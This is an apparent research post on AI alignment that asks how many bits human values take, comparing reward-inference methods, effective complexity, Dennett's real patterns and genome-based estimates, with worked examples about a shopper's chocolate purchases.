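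This objection matters a great deal for the count, because the rule gives a bit of complexity the same weight as a bit of difficulty. Suppose the shopper loves a song that takes 50 bits to specify, and accounting for how often she hears it adds only five bits of difficulty. Leaving the song out raises the score by 45, so the rule leaves it out. Conversely, if an addict wants to quit but is ingenious at obtaining the drug, the rule will include the drug in the goal it returns. The resulting number is the size of the simplest goal that a person pursues effectively.

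The rule also doesn't always determine a single utility function. In the comments on Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a reader asked whether one could change a utility function far from the optimal policy without making that policy worse. Kosoy agreed that this made a conjecture in the piece false as stated. For instance, the new function could be zero after some action that the agent never takes. Such changes should hardly affect the count, since the rule penalizes needless additions. But they could affect an AI that maximizes the function and is willing to take that action.

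Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that nobody can apply the rule exactly, because it requires a search over all utility functions. They propose a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by drawing a random reward function and solving for a nearly optimal policy. Then they train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A policy that the classifier places in the second group with 90% probability gets a score of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies tended not to do.

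Xu and Rivera use sparsity instead of complexity, so a reward function counts as simple if it is zero almost everywhere. Sparsity is only a rough substitute, since "1 for every minute in the sun" is short to describe but not sparse. Their score also measures how goal-directed a policy is without identifying the goal, so it does not give the number of bits that values take.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines such a count. Its "utility complexity" is the length of the shortest program for weighting outcomes that makes an agent's actions optimal. Taken literally, this definition allows a constant utility function, which makes every action optimal, so the count is close to zero. If the agent's actions have to be the only optimal ones, the utility function must include every mistake as part of the goal, and the simple agent's count could be as high as 400 bits.

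### Scoring goals by how well they predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each average utility the agent could reach. The score is the most that any of these policies improves on uniform guessing in predicting the agent's choices.

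In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and runs toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse runs toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit.

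A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative number, leaves the score unchanged. Wanting chocolate and wanting to avoid it therefore always get the same score. In a footnote, they say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They also give a fix, making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, but leave it out for simplicity.

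When the utility function is unknown, the score used is the highest in a class of candidate functions, so the result depends heavily on which class is chosen. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions in each of 1,000 states and picks the one it prefers in 900 of them. Its intended reward function, which gives 1 for that action and 0 for the others, scores about 1,370 bits. R_π, which rewards following the agent's policy, predicts every choice and scores 2,000 bits, the maximum. If R_π is in the class, no other reward function can score higher.

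Subtracting the complexity of each reward function doesn't help. If the 100 errors are random, the policy takes about 730 bits, 100 for the goal and 630 for the errors, and both reward functions score about 1,270. If the errors follow a pattern and the policy takes only 400 bits, R_π scores higher, 1,600 to 1,270. The best predictions for any one utility function allow only for random error, so a systematic error takes fewer bits to describe as part of the goal than as a list of separate mistakes.

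### Assumed models of error

The other approach is to fix the planner first. Lazzati and Metelli tabulate which reward functions remain possible under each of several common assumptions about the planner. If the person acts optimally, the reward function can be any under which no policy earns more than the person's. If the person may fall short of the optimum by up to t, more reward functions remain possible. Both sets contain the constant reward, so neither assumption raises the lower limit on the number of bits above zero.

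*Noisy rationality*, the most common assumption, does exclude it, unless the person acts uniformly at random. A noisily rational person chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(κR(a)). The rationality parameter κ is 0 for someone who chooses at random and grows as the person errs less. (Most papers write β for it, which already stands for the discount here.)

Suppose the shopper buys chocolate on 80% of her visits to the till and in 10% of her online orders, and κ is 1. The reward for buying, relative to not buying, is then the logarithm of the odds, which is ln 4 (about 1.4) at the till and ln(1/9) (about −2.2) online. Noisy rationality thus represents her weak self-control as a preference that depends on where she is. It turns nearly everything in the simple agent's policy into reward in the same way, so the count is about 400 bits instead of 100.

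If an observer assumes that chocolate has the same value everywhere, the value they infer depends on where they looked. Over 50 visits and 50 orders, she buys 45 times, which gives chocolate a value of −0.2. Over 80 visits and 20 orders, she buys 66 times, which gives +0.66. Watching longer makes these figures more precise but doesn't make either one right. Armstrong and Mindermann write in their review of earlier work that repeated mistakes throw off the inference.

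One remedy is to include particular biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for hyperbolic discounting, among other biases. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Suppose eating chocolate is worth 2 to the shopper, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 10 nine days later. At the till, the chocolate counts for 2 and the benefit for 10/10 = 1, so she buys it. If she shops online, the chocolate would arrive in three days and the benefit in twelve, so the chocolate counts for 2/4 = 0.5 and the benefit for 10/13 = 0.77, and she doesn't order it. A single reward function, in which skipping the chocolate is worth more than eating it, explains both choices.

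That result depends on counting impatience as an error, but an economist might call it a taste. The accuracy of the reward function also depends on the list of biases. If she buys sweets at the till because they look more appetizing there, the model will still attribute her purchases to impatience.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss deriving the list instead of choosing it. Some psychologists treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time, and many biases might turn out to be optimal in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the derivation would be extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

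### Varying the rationality parameter

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep noisy rationality but let κ differ from one choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of AI answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers usually fix κ at 1 for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower κ as D rises:

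κ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets where κ starts to fall, and k sets how steeply. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a κ of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the second choice has almost no effect on the reward model. The estimate is about the chosen answer rather than the question, so if a question invites a bias and the person avoids it, the choice keeps its full weight.

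They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. For each question, they simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the resulting rewards, which raised its rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 67.6%. The rate fell to about 1.7% for models trained on the same data with a fixed κ, because they learned the bias.

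The method's gain over fixed κ depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the gain was more than 80 percentage points. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The judge was also systematically wrong about the direction of certain biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to decide whether to reverse the judge's scores for that bias. Those decisions amount to at most 29 bits. The judge already contained nearly all the other information about what counts as a bias.

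The value inferred for chocolate can depend heavily on the judge. The shopper's 80 visits and 20 orders gave chocolate a value of +0.66. If the judge gives D = 0.9 to every purchase at the till and 0.1 to everything else, the value falls to about −2.6. If it instead attributes her turning down chocolate to guilt and gives those choices D = 0.9, the value rises to about +5.4.

The judge could be checked in the experiment because the questions had correct answers, many of them from probability theory, but nobody has a correct answer for whether the shopper should want chocolate. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense seems fair for mistakes in probability, but much less so for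 matters of taste.

### When the model of error is slightly wrong

Every assumed model of people will be wrong in some details. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that inference with a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward function. Noisy rationality, for example, is guaranteed to lead to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other, which the shopper who wants to diet does not do at the till.

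The size of the error in the model does not reliably predict the size of the error in the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues report a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters.

A simpler example shows how that can happen. Suppose a customer buys chocolate on 999 of 1,000 visits. Under noisy rationality with κ = 1, chocolate is worth ln 999, about 6.9, more to this customer than no chocolate. Now suppose that one purchase in 1,000 fails because the customer drops the bar and walks off. These drops explain the missed purchase without any noise in the customer's choices, so a value of 20 fits as well as 2,000. The two models' predictions differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but one model gives a definite value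 and the other sets almost no upper limit.

Here the ranking is still correct and only the size of the preference is wrong. That may be harmless for an assistant that buys one chocolate bar at a time, but it matters once the assistant has to weigh chocolate against something else. It also matters for the bit count, because someone has to decide how many digits of the preference's size to include.

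### Learning the errors from known rewards

If people's rewards were known in some situations, a learner could find out how they err there and apply that knowledge in other situations. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, in small grid worlds. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, one algorithm from that work trained a neural network on pairs of reward functions and policies until it could predict the policy from the reward. The network then served as the planner. Given a new policy, the algorithm adjusted the reward function until the network's prediction matched that policy. A related approach starts from noisy rationality and adapts the planner to fit the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann called it "a promising first try".

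Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without a model of the planner. The training tasks include both recorded behavior and states labeled with the true reward. They prove that, under technical conditions and with enough data, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behavior, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that maximizes this average has the highest expected reward possible given the same evidence.

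They tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In the full version, the network received data from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings of behavior and 10,000 labeled states. They scored the inferred reward by training a robot on it and measuring the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the robot closed. A score of 1 means the robot reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer.

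| Task | Behavior shown | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | Gestures toward the goal, without picking anything up | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Reach a point | Circling around a wrong position | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reach a point, with 80 tasks and 100 labels each | Circling around a wrong position | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Methods that imitate the behavior scored 0 or less on the gestures and the circling. The network did well even when the arm always went to a wrong point, as long as the error was consistent enough to reverse. On the grid worlds from 2019, a version of the method matched or beat the older algorithm for every type of error tested. It failed mostly where the labeled states didn't cover places that the trained robot visited. The inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, which the robot exploited.

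All of this requires that people err in the same way during training and afterward. It also requires true rewards to train on. The experiments took these from the simulator, but nobody can look up a shopper's true reward. Schwarzer and colleagues note that earlier researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable, which is a normative assumption but hardly a controversial one. An experimenter could also pay people to win a game and assume that they want the money and make the same kinds of mistakes when they shop.

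The values the network learns for the shopper depend on the labels. Suppose the training data include many people who buy chocolate at the till but not online, and labelers describe 70% of them as failed dieters. If the reward is 1 for whichever option a person wants, the network will learn a value of 0.3 for chocolate and 0.7 for no chocolate. If other labelers describe 70% of the same people as chocolate lovers who feel guilty, it will learn 0.7 for chocolate and 0.3 for no chocolate.

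Averaging also makes the length of the learned reward a poor measure of how many bits a person's values take. If half the labels favor one option and half favor the other, the learned reward is 0.5 for both. This constant function takes almost no bits, although every person in the data has a definite preference. An average over many complicated rewards could instead take far more bits than any one person's reward.

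### Looking inside the agent

Two programs can produce the same action for different reasons, and someone who can read the programs may be able to tell which reason applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner.

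A poker player who calls against Bob may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to him, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. *Poker example* observes that her call limits the combination of belief and preference but neither one alone. Two possible beliefs and two possible preferences make four combinations, and the call excludes two, so one bit is still missing.

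Here are two programs she might be running. The 20% is an illustrative figure.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| How she estimates her chance of winning | From her cards and the shared cards | From Bob's behavior |
| When she calls | If the chance is above 50% | If the chance is below 50% |
| Estimate in this hand | 99.9% | 20% |
| Action | Call | Call |

Anyone who could read the program would know what she wants. In practice, an observer might also watch her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those hands would again require normative assumptions.

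Reading the program works only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the names are missing from the program in the right-hand column. It computes a number x that is low when Bob behaves confidently, and Alice calls if x is below 50%. If x is her chance of winning, she takes confidence as a sign of strength and wants to lose. If x is her chance of losing, she takes confidence as a sign of bluffing and wants to win. The code is the same in both cases, so the reversed split also arises inside the program.

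Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help with the human version, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. An observer could check whether x changes along with other signs that Alice expects to win. That would help, but someone would still have to decide which signs count.

Even correct labels don't always separate preferences from mistakes. In a variant from *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Alice mixes the two estimates of her chance of winning, giving a weight a to the cards and 1 − a to Bob's behavior, and calls if the result is above 50%. If the cards suggest 99.9% and Bob's behavior suggests 20%, she calls whenever a is above about 0.38. An observer who reads a = 0.3 in her program learns that she would fold a nearly certain win because Bob looks confident,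 but not whether she is misjudging the odds or enjoys trusting her reading of people.

The number of bits needed for the labels depends on how the agent works. Unlike a brain, the two programs have a short list of parts, with six named inputs, variables and functions between them. Choosing each name from a list of 1,000 concepts would take about 60 bits in all.

### What each method does to the count

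For the agent with simple values, the methods give these counts:

| Method | Reward function it returns | Bits | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's rule | The intended one, or a simpler means to it | 100, or fewer | A useful subgoal that is shorter to describe |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, any utility function allowed | Reward for following the policy | 400 | A narrower class of utility functions |
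| Noisy rationality | Close to the reward for following the policy | About 400 | Limits on what the reward may depend on |
| A list of biases | The intended one, if the list describes the agent's planner | 100 | A different list |
| Rationality adjusted by a judge | Depends on the judge | Not fixed | A different judge |
| Learning from known rewards | An average of the labeled rewards | Not fixed | Different labels |
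| Reading the program | Whatever part somebody identifies as the goal | 100, if the program has such a part | Different labels for its parts |

Kosoy's rule comes closest to determining the count from behavior alone. It requires no separate judgment about each mistake, and its answer can stay the same when the programming language changes. But the count leaves out whatever a person values but pursues badly, which seems wrong when the purpose is to help people get what they want. Noisy rationality also gives a definite number, by counting systematic mistakes as values.

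A list of biases, a judge or a set of labels can exclude such mistakes, but only because somebody has already decided what a mistake is. That decision has a cost in bits. If only one reward function R yields the policy under a given planner p, a search can find it, so

K(R|π) ≤ K(p|π) + a constant.

Stating the model of error therefore takes at least about K(R*|π) bits, the information about the intended reward function that was missing from the behavior. Hyperbolic discounting adds only a formula and a number or two. The judge used by Horter and colleagues has seven billion parameters, and it adds few bits only if we treat it as given and count K(R|D) instead.

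## Deciding whether a count that depends on the split is arbitrary

For the agent with simple values, one method gives 100 bits and another gives 400, and each result depends on someone's decision about what counts as a mistake. The number may be arbitrary, or it may become definite once someone says what the split between preferences and mistakes is for. Facts beyond behavior, such as what goes on in a person's brain, could also settle the split, whether or not anyone knows them. Researchers who measure complexity have had a similar dispute about a number that depends on dividing an object into a regular part and a random part.

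### Effective complexity

A long string of coin tosses has a very high Kolmogorov complexity, although most people would say it has no structure. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed a measure called *effective complexity*, which is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever the observer treats as random or incidental.

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities. In *Effective complexity*, Céspedes and Fuentes (2019) summarize him as concluding that the object therefore has no unique effective complexity, and that plain Kolmogorov complexity is a better measure of information.

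*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) uses sea level as an example. The sea surface is about twenty kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies from place to place, and about 0.2 meters higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, currents and wind. An oceanographer interested only in the Earth's rotation can describe the regular part with one short formula and call the rest noise. One who studies currents needs a much longer description, so the two would report different effective complexities for the same measurements.

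Céspedes and Fuentes accept that the regularities aren't unique. They reply that defining the context of the investigation well enough can in principle make the value of effective complexity unique. That value then carries information about the investigation as well as the object.

A formal definition shows what such a context has to contain. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, represent the regularities of a string x by a probability distribution E over strings. K(E) is the length of the shortest description of the distribution. Its entropy, H(E), is roughly the number of further bits needed to pick out one typical string. The distribution has to pass two tests:

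- x is typical of E, meaning that its probability is not much lower than 2^−H(E);
- the total, K(E) + H(E), is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a tolerance that somebody chooses.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the distributions that pass.

We can try this on the earlier agent that takes its preferred action in 900 of 1,000 states and errs at random in the other 100. Its policy takes about 730 bits, 100 for the goal and 630 for the errors. Leaving out fixed overheads, four possible explanations are:

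| What the explanation treats as regular | Regular bits | Random bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any list of choices is equally likely | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The agent has some 100-bit goal and errs in a tenth of states | 0 | 730 | 730 |
| The agent has this particular goal and errs in a tenth of states | 100 | 630 | 730 |
| The goal and every single error | 730 | 0 | 730 |

The explanation that treats nothing as regular fails the second test unless the tolerance is about 1,300 bits. The test would also remove some of the freedom in the sea-level example, because leaving out a pattern that compresses the data makes the total longer. But the other three explanations pass, and the one with the smallest regular part doesn't specify the agent's goal. Gell-Mann and Lloyd expected this problem and wrote, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" (quoted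 in Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2011, *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*).

That claim is slightly too strong, because Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their own length. But they also prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold takes astronomically long to compute from a short description. A brain makes each of its choices in seconds, so a person's policy is probably not such a string.

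The remedy is to consider only distributions in a set C, which the observer chooses. Ay and colleagues say an observer may exclude a distribution because they know something about the process that produced the data, or because they consider some property of the data important. A physicist who thinks it matters that the fine-structure constant is about 1/137 will reject any theory that makes this value a coincidence, and will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who doesn't care. In the table, an observer who requires the explanation to predict the agent's particular goal gets 100 bits, and one who also requires it to predict every error gets 730. Fixing C, the tolerances and the programming language makes the number unique.

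### Where the comparison with values fails

The constraint C serves the same purpose as a normative assumption. Simplicity alone allows an almost empty regular part, just as it allows a reward of zero, so getting a sensible number requires an added judgment. The counterpart to McAllister's preference for Kolmogorov complexity is to report K(π) and give up on counting values separately.

The judgments are about different things, though. Anyone can measure the fine-structure constant, so physicists who disagree about C disagree only about whether a theory has to explain its value. A list of the shopper's choices doesn't show which purchases were mistakes. She gives in at the till as regularly as she holds back online, so a count of regularities includes both. For the agent with simple values and a systematic bias, an explanation that predicts everything it does has 400 regular bits, 300 of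 which describe the planner. To count only the 100 that describe the goal, the observer would have to specify in C which regularities make up the goal, which is what is in dispute.

People can also study different patterns in the same data without conflict. McAllister argues that every pattern in a set of data is real, because something in the world must have caused each component of the data. For instance, astronomers studying stars disregarded the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their measurements. A later researcher used the same lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. The astronomers had made no mistake. But an assistant can't act on both readings of the shopper, because it has to either buy the chocolate or not.

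### Changing the split and changing the language

K already depends on a convention, the programming language, and few people call it arbitrary for that reason. The choice of split has a much larger effect than the choice of language, which is a reason not to treat the two alike. Suppose each of two languages can simulate the other with a 500-bit program, about the size Kolmogorov expected for reasonable languages. The table compares the most that switching languages can change K(R) with the range of K(R) over near-shortest splits.

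| K(π) in bits | Largest change from switching language | As a share of K(π) | Range from switching split | As a share of K(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | About 1,000 | About 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | About 1,000,000 | About 100% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500 | 0.00005% | About 1,000,000,000 | About 100% |

The difference remains if we compare the two fixed languages with two fixed rules for splitting, which may be fairer than comparing them with every possible split. Suppose one rule always chooses the reward of zero and the other always chooses the reward for following the policy. The gap between their counts is about K(π), because turning a reward of zero into the reward for following a policy takes the policy itself. This gap therefore grows with the complexity of the person. The gap between two languages stays within 500 bits, because one interpreter translates every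 program from one language into the other.

The choice of language has a limited effect on the count only if people choose their languages before they look at the object being described. Otherwise somebody could pick a language built around a single split, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann imagine. Agreeing on a standard language in advance prevents this and leaves a modest uncertainty in the count. Agreeing on a splitting rule in advance also prevents cheating, but a different rule could still have given a completely different count.

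The count is therefore arbitrary if behavior and simplicity are the only grounds for choosing a split, but people usually have other grounds. For example, nobody who wanted to help the shopper would choose the reward of zero, because it gives no guidance about what to do for her.

### Patterns that help with prediction

Prediction is one purpose that might select a split. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses it to explain in what sense beliefs and desires are real. The paper starts with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. If a picture shows five black bars with a random tenth of the dots wrong, listing the errors takes about 420 bits, and describing the bars takes a few more. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. If half the dots are wrong,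 listing the errors takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Several patterns in the same data can pass this test. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones assumes the simple bars and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and so makes fewer errors but works harder on each bet.

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree. When Brown wrongly predicts whether she will order the steak or the lobster, Brown attributes the error to noise, and Jones does the same with other wrong predictions. Both accounts may predict her well over the long run, even though they differ on which parts of her behavior are noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

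Jones and Brown sometimes make different predictions, which two splits of a full policy never do. A footnote in Dennett's paper describes a closer case, in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which machine it really is.

The test for real patterns doesn't help us choose a split. The policy of the agent with simple values takes 2,000 bits as a list and 400 as a program, and every near-shortest split shortens the description by the same amount, including the one with a reward of zero. By this standard the policy contains a real pattern, but nothing determines how much of the pattern is preference.

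Dennett also considers how much work a prediction takes, which is more useful. He imagines a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Calculating its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Somebody who treats it as a chess player can look for a good move instead. The degenerate splits offer no shortcut, because using them to predict an action means running the whole policy. An observer who wants to predict actions with little computation therefore has a reason to reject them, but no reason to reject the reversed split, since looking for the worst move by the negated reward takes no more work than looking for the best move by the original one.

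### Interpreting people in order to help them

Armstrong regards a person's preferences as an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he explains that we interpret people this way to work out what they want so that somebody can satisfy it, whereas Dennett treats things as agents to predict them.

The two purposes feel alike to us because we use empathy for both. Armstrong suggests that people's goals evolved together with their expectations of how others will act on goals, so working out what somebody wants also helps us predict them. An AI without human empathy could predict people perfectly by other means and still conclude that they are fully rational. Armstrong writes, "It would not be wrong". For such an AI, the shopper's reward function could be the reward for following her policy, and the count would be about K(π).

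So a count can be definite relative to a purpose, but "helping her" is too vague a purpose. Two friends who both want the best for the shopper may disagree about the chocolate. Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what makes people with inconsistent choices better off. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, propose a numerical version of Dennett's approach for making these judgments. They also say that the models need a principled account of errant choice, which the two friends lack.

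Anyone who states a count therefore has to state the standard of error along with the purpose. Adding "for an assistant that treats impatience as a mistake" to "100 bits" makes it a definite claim about the agent with simple values, at least once the programming language is fixed.

### Facts beyond behavior

The commenter Veedrac objected to Armstrong's view. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and says that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. On Veedrac's account, a reward function only puts numbers on such facts, like a temperature scale. Somebody could give hotter objects lower numbers, and a simplicity prior would hardly favor either scale, but there would still be a fact about which of two objects is hotter.

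Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not attribute any specific set of preferences to us. He thinks it is enough that people can define their preferences to some extent through empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asked whether that would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience.

The shopper's feelings are a good reason to reject the reversed split. If burning her hand hurts, and pain is bad for her, then an account in which she wants to burn her hand but always fails is false, even if it fits everything she does. Her feelings would supply the one bit needed to choose between R and −R. They are less helpful for interpreting her choice of chocolate, which she may enjoy while eating it and regret an hour later. Both feelings are facts about her, but somebody still has to decide how much each counts.

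Facts about her brain might settle more. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) argues that an economics that separates errors from preferences needs more than behavioral dispositions, and distinguishes an algebraic level of analysis from an algorithmic one. At the algorithmic level, two people who make the same choices can differ in how they arrive at them, as the two poker programs did.

Whether this would give a definite K(R) depends on what the brain contains. Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor the view that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, whose effects we see through noise. Similarly, a program could have made the picture of the bars by printing perfect bars and then adding errors, and anyone who read the program could see which dots were errors. If the shopper's brain stored a reward function in the same way, the function's size would be a fact about her.

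But Dennett also makes nearly the same picture by a different process. He scatters black dots most densely around five vertical lines, then repeatedly picks a random vertical strip of three dots and gives all three the majority color. This gradually produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step specifies where an edge should be. A brain could likewise produce behavior that looks goal-directed without storing the goal anywhere. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) finds serious conceptual difficulties both with proposals that look for hidden objectives behind inconsistent choices and with proposals that assume well-being can be measured directly.

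Facts beyond behavior could also settle only part of the split. Suppose the shopper's feelings and brain show clearly that certain patterns in her behavior are preferences, and that these take 100,000 bits to describe. Suppose also that 20 other habits could reasonably count as either preferences or mistakes, and that each would add 1,000 bits to the reward function if counted as a preference. Her values would then take between 100,000 and 120,000 bits, depending on the choice of purpose. If the facts settled very little, the range would be nearly as wide as it is for behavior alone. Nobody has measured how much of a real person's behavior falls into each group.

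## Judging published estimates and comparisons with training data

Published estimates of how many bits human values take rarely specify the split between preferences and mistakes, how much error is allowed, or what the reader may take for granted. We can usually work these out from how the writer reached the estimate, and it often turns out to measure something other than K(R).

### An estimate from manuals

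The forum post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates that human values take between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes (800 million to 8 trillion bits), which would fit on a USB stick.

The range comes from imagining what an AI would have to read. Zookeepers keep most species alive by reading books by earlier zookeepers, who learned partly from the animals that died, rather than by analyzing genomes. Ten 1,000-page volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine come to roughly 10^8 bytes. Parenting gives a similar figure. A handful of good books, about 10^7 bytes, noticeably changes how people raise children, so everything parents need to learn might take ten times that. The high end allows for a hundred illustrated 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and ergonomics.

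The estimate covers only what developers would have to put in at the start so that an AI that keeps learning would head in the right direction. It does not cover a finished model of human values, which, according to the post, would likely be vast in any usable format. The figure is also conditional on the AI having a language model and a crawl of the internet, whose information is not counted.

Most of the text in such manuals is about means, such as the dose of a medicine that keeps an animal healthy, and only a small part concerns what the animal wants. The authors use their own judgment to separate preferences from mistakes. One parenting book may treat a tantrum at bedtime as tiredness, while another may treat it as a preference that parents should respect. The two books could have the same number of pages even though they separate preferences from mistakes differently.

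If the internet crawl already contains the books, the AI needs only their titles. Picking one book out of 100 million takes 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 books takes 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes, instead of up to 8 trillion bits. The post mentions this option, describing it as a bibliography plus a program that translates human concepts into the AI's. The first comment under the post points out that complexity relative to a snapshot of the internet would be much lower and more relevant. So the published range applies only to an AI that doesn't have access to the books or can't understand them.

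The low figure also depends on a low standard. The post grants that zoo animals don't live especially well, but argues that a future of that quality would be better than extinction and could improve, because people can say what is wrong. It adds that most of the data would be secondary, so values that were 99.9% right might be good enough. A lower standard makes more reward functions acceptable, which can reduce the bit count because the count depends on the shortest acceptable one.

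### The genome as a ceiling

The same post gives an upper limit of about 10^10 bytes. That is enough for the genomes of humans and the crops they need, some biochemistry, and facts about the Earth such as its climate. With unlimited computing power, someone could simulate whole societies from these data and study them until their values were clear. The post concludes that human values, leaving out history and social context, can't take many more bits than the genome.

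This upper bound is one hundredth of the top of the post's own range. The two figures are consistent because the simulation would need an absurd amount of computing power, while an AI only slightly smarter than people could read the manuals.

What the genome limits is the description of a human organism. Call the listed data G. A simulator running on G produces a person and, given some surroundings, that person's behavior. The shopper's own policy also depends on her upbringing and everything else that has happened to her, which we can call E. Together, G and E are enough to compute π. Getting from π to her values takes K(R*|π) further bits, so

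K(R*) ≤ K(G, E) + K(R*|π) + a constant.

The ceiling in the post leaves out K(R*|π). Simulated research could fill that gap, but somebody would have to specify which of its results counts as the answer. The rule "take whatever the simulated people agree on after a thousand years of study" is short and gives a definite result if they do agree, but using it means assuming that this result is the intended reward function.

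The missing bits may be few compared with the ceiling. If separating preferences from mistakes took 300,000 bits, as in an earlier invented example, those bits would add 0.0004% to a ceiling of 80 billion bits. But someone who had everything except those bits would have a simulated person and no way to tell what that person wants, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the reward function is missing.

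*The big picture of alignment talk part 1* uses the size of the genome to limit the complexity of the *generators* of human values, the inborn machinery that turns experience into values. The speaker argues that because the genome is small, the generators can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. When a reader asked whether this contradicted the complexity-of-value thesis, the speaker replied that simple generators can take in a lot of data from the world and produce complicated values.

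If the generators g and the environment E together determine a person's values R, then K(R|E) ≤ K(g) + a constant. This does little to bound K(R), because a lifetime of experience could take far more bits than the generators. Commenters pointed out that Stone Age people had different values from ours and that many of the values we care about are cultural. The speaker found that plausible and treated culture as part of the environment. That is fair for K(R|E), but it only moves the cultural bits into E. Another commenter objected to leaving out genes that seem unrelated to the brain, since a thyroid disorder changes people's moods and so the values they express. Including those genes would raise the estimate of K(g) itself.

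### Few dimensions and long descriptions

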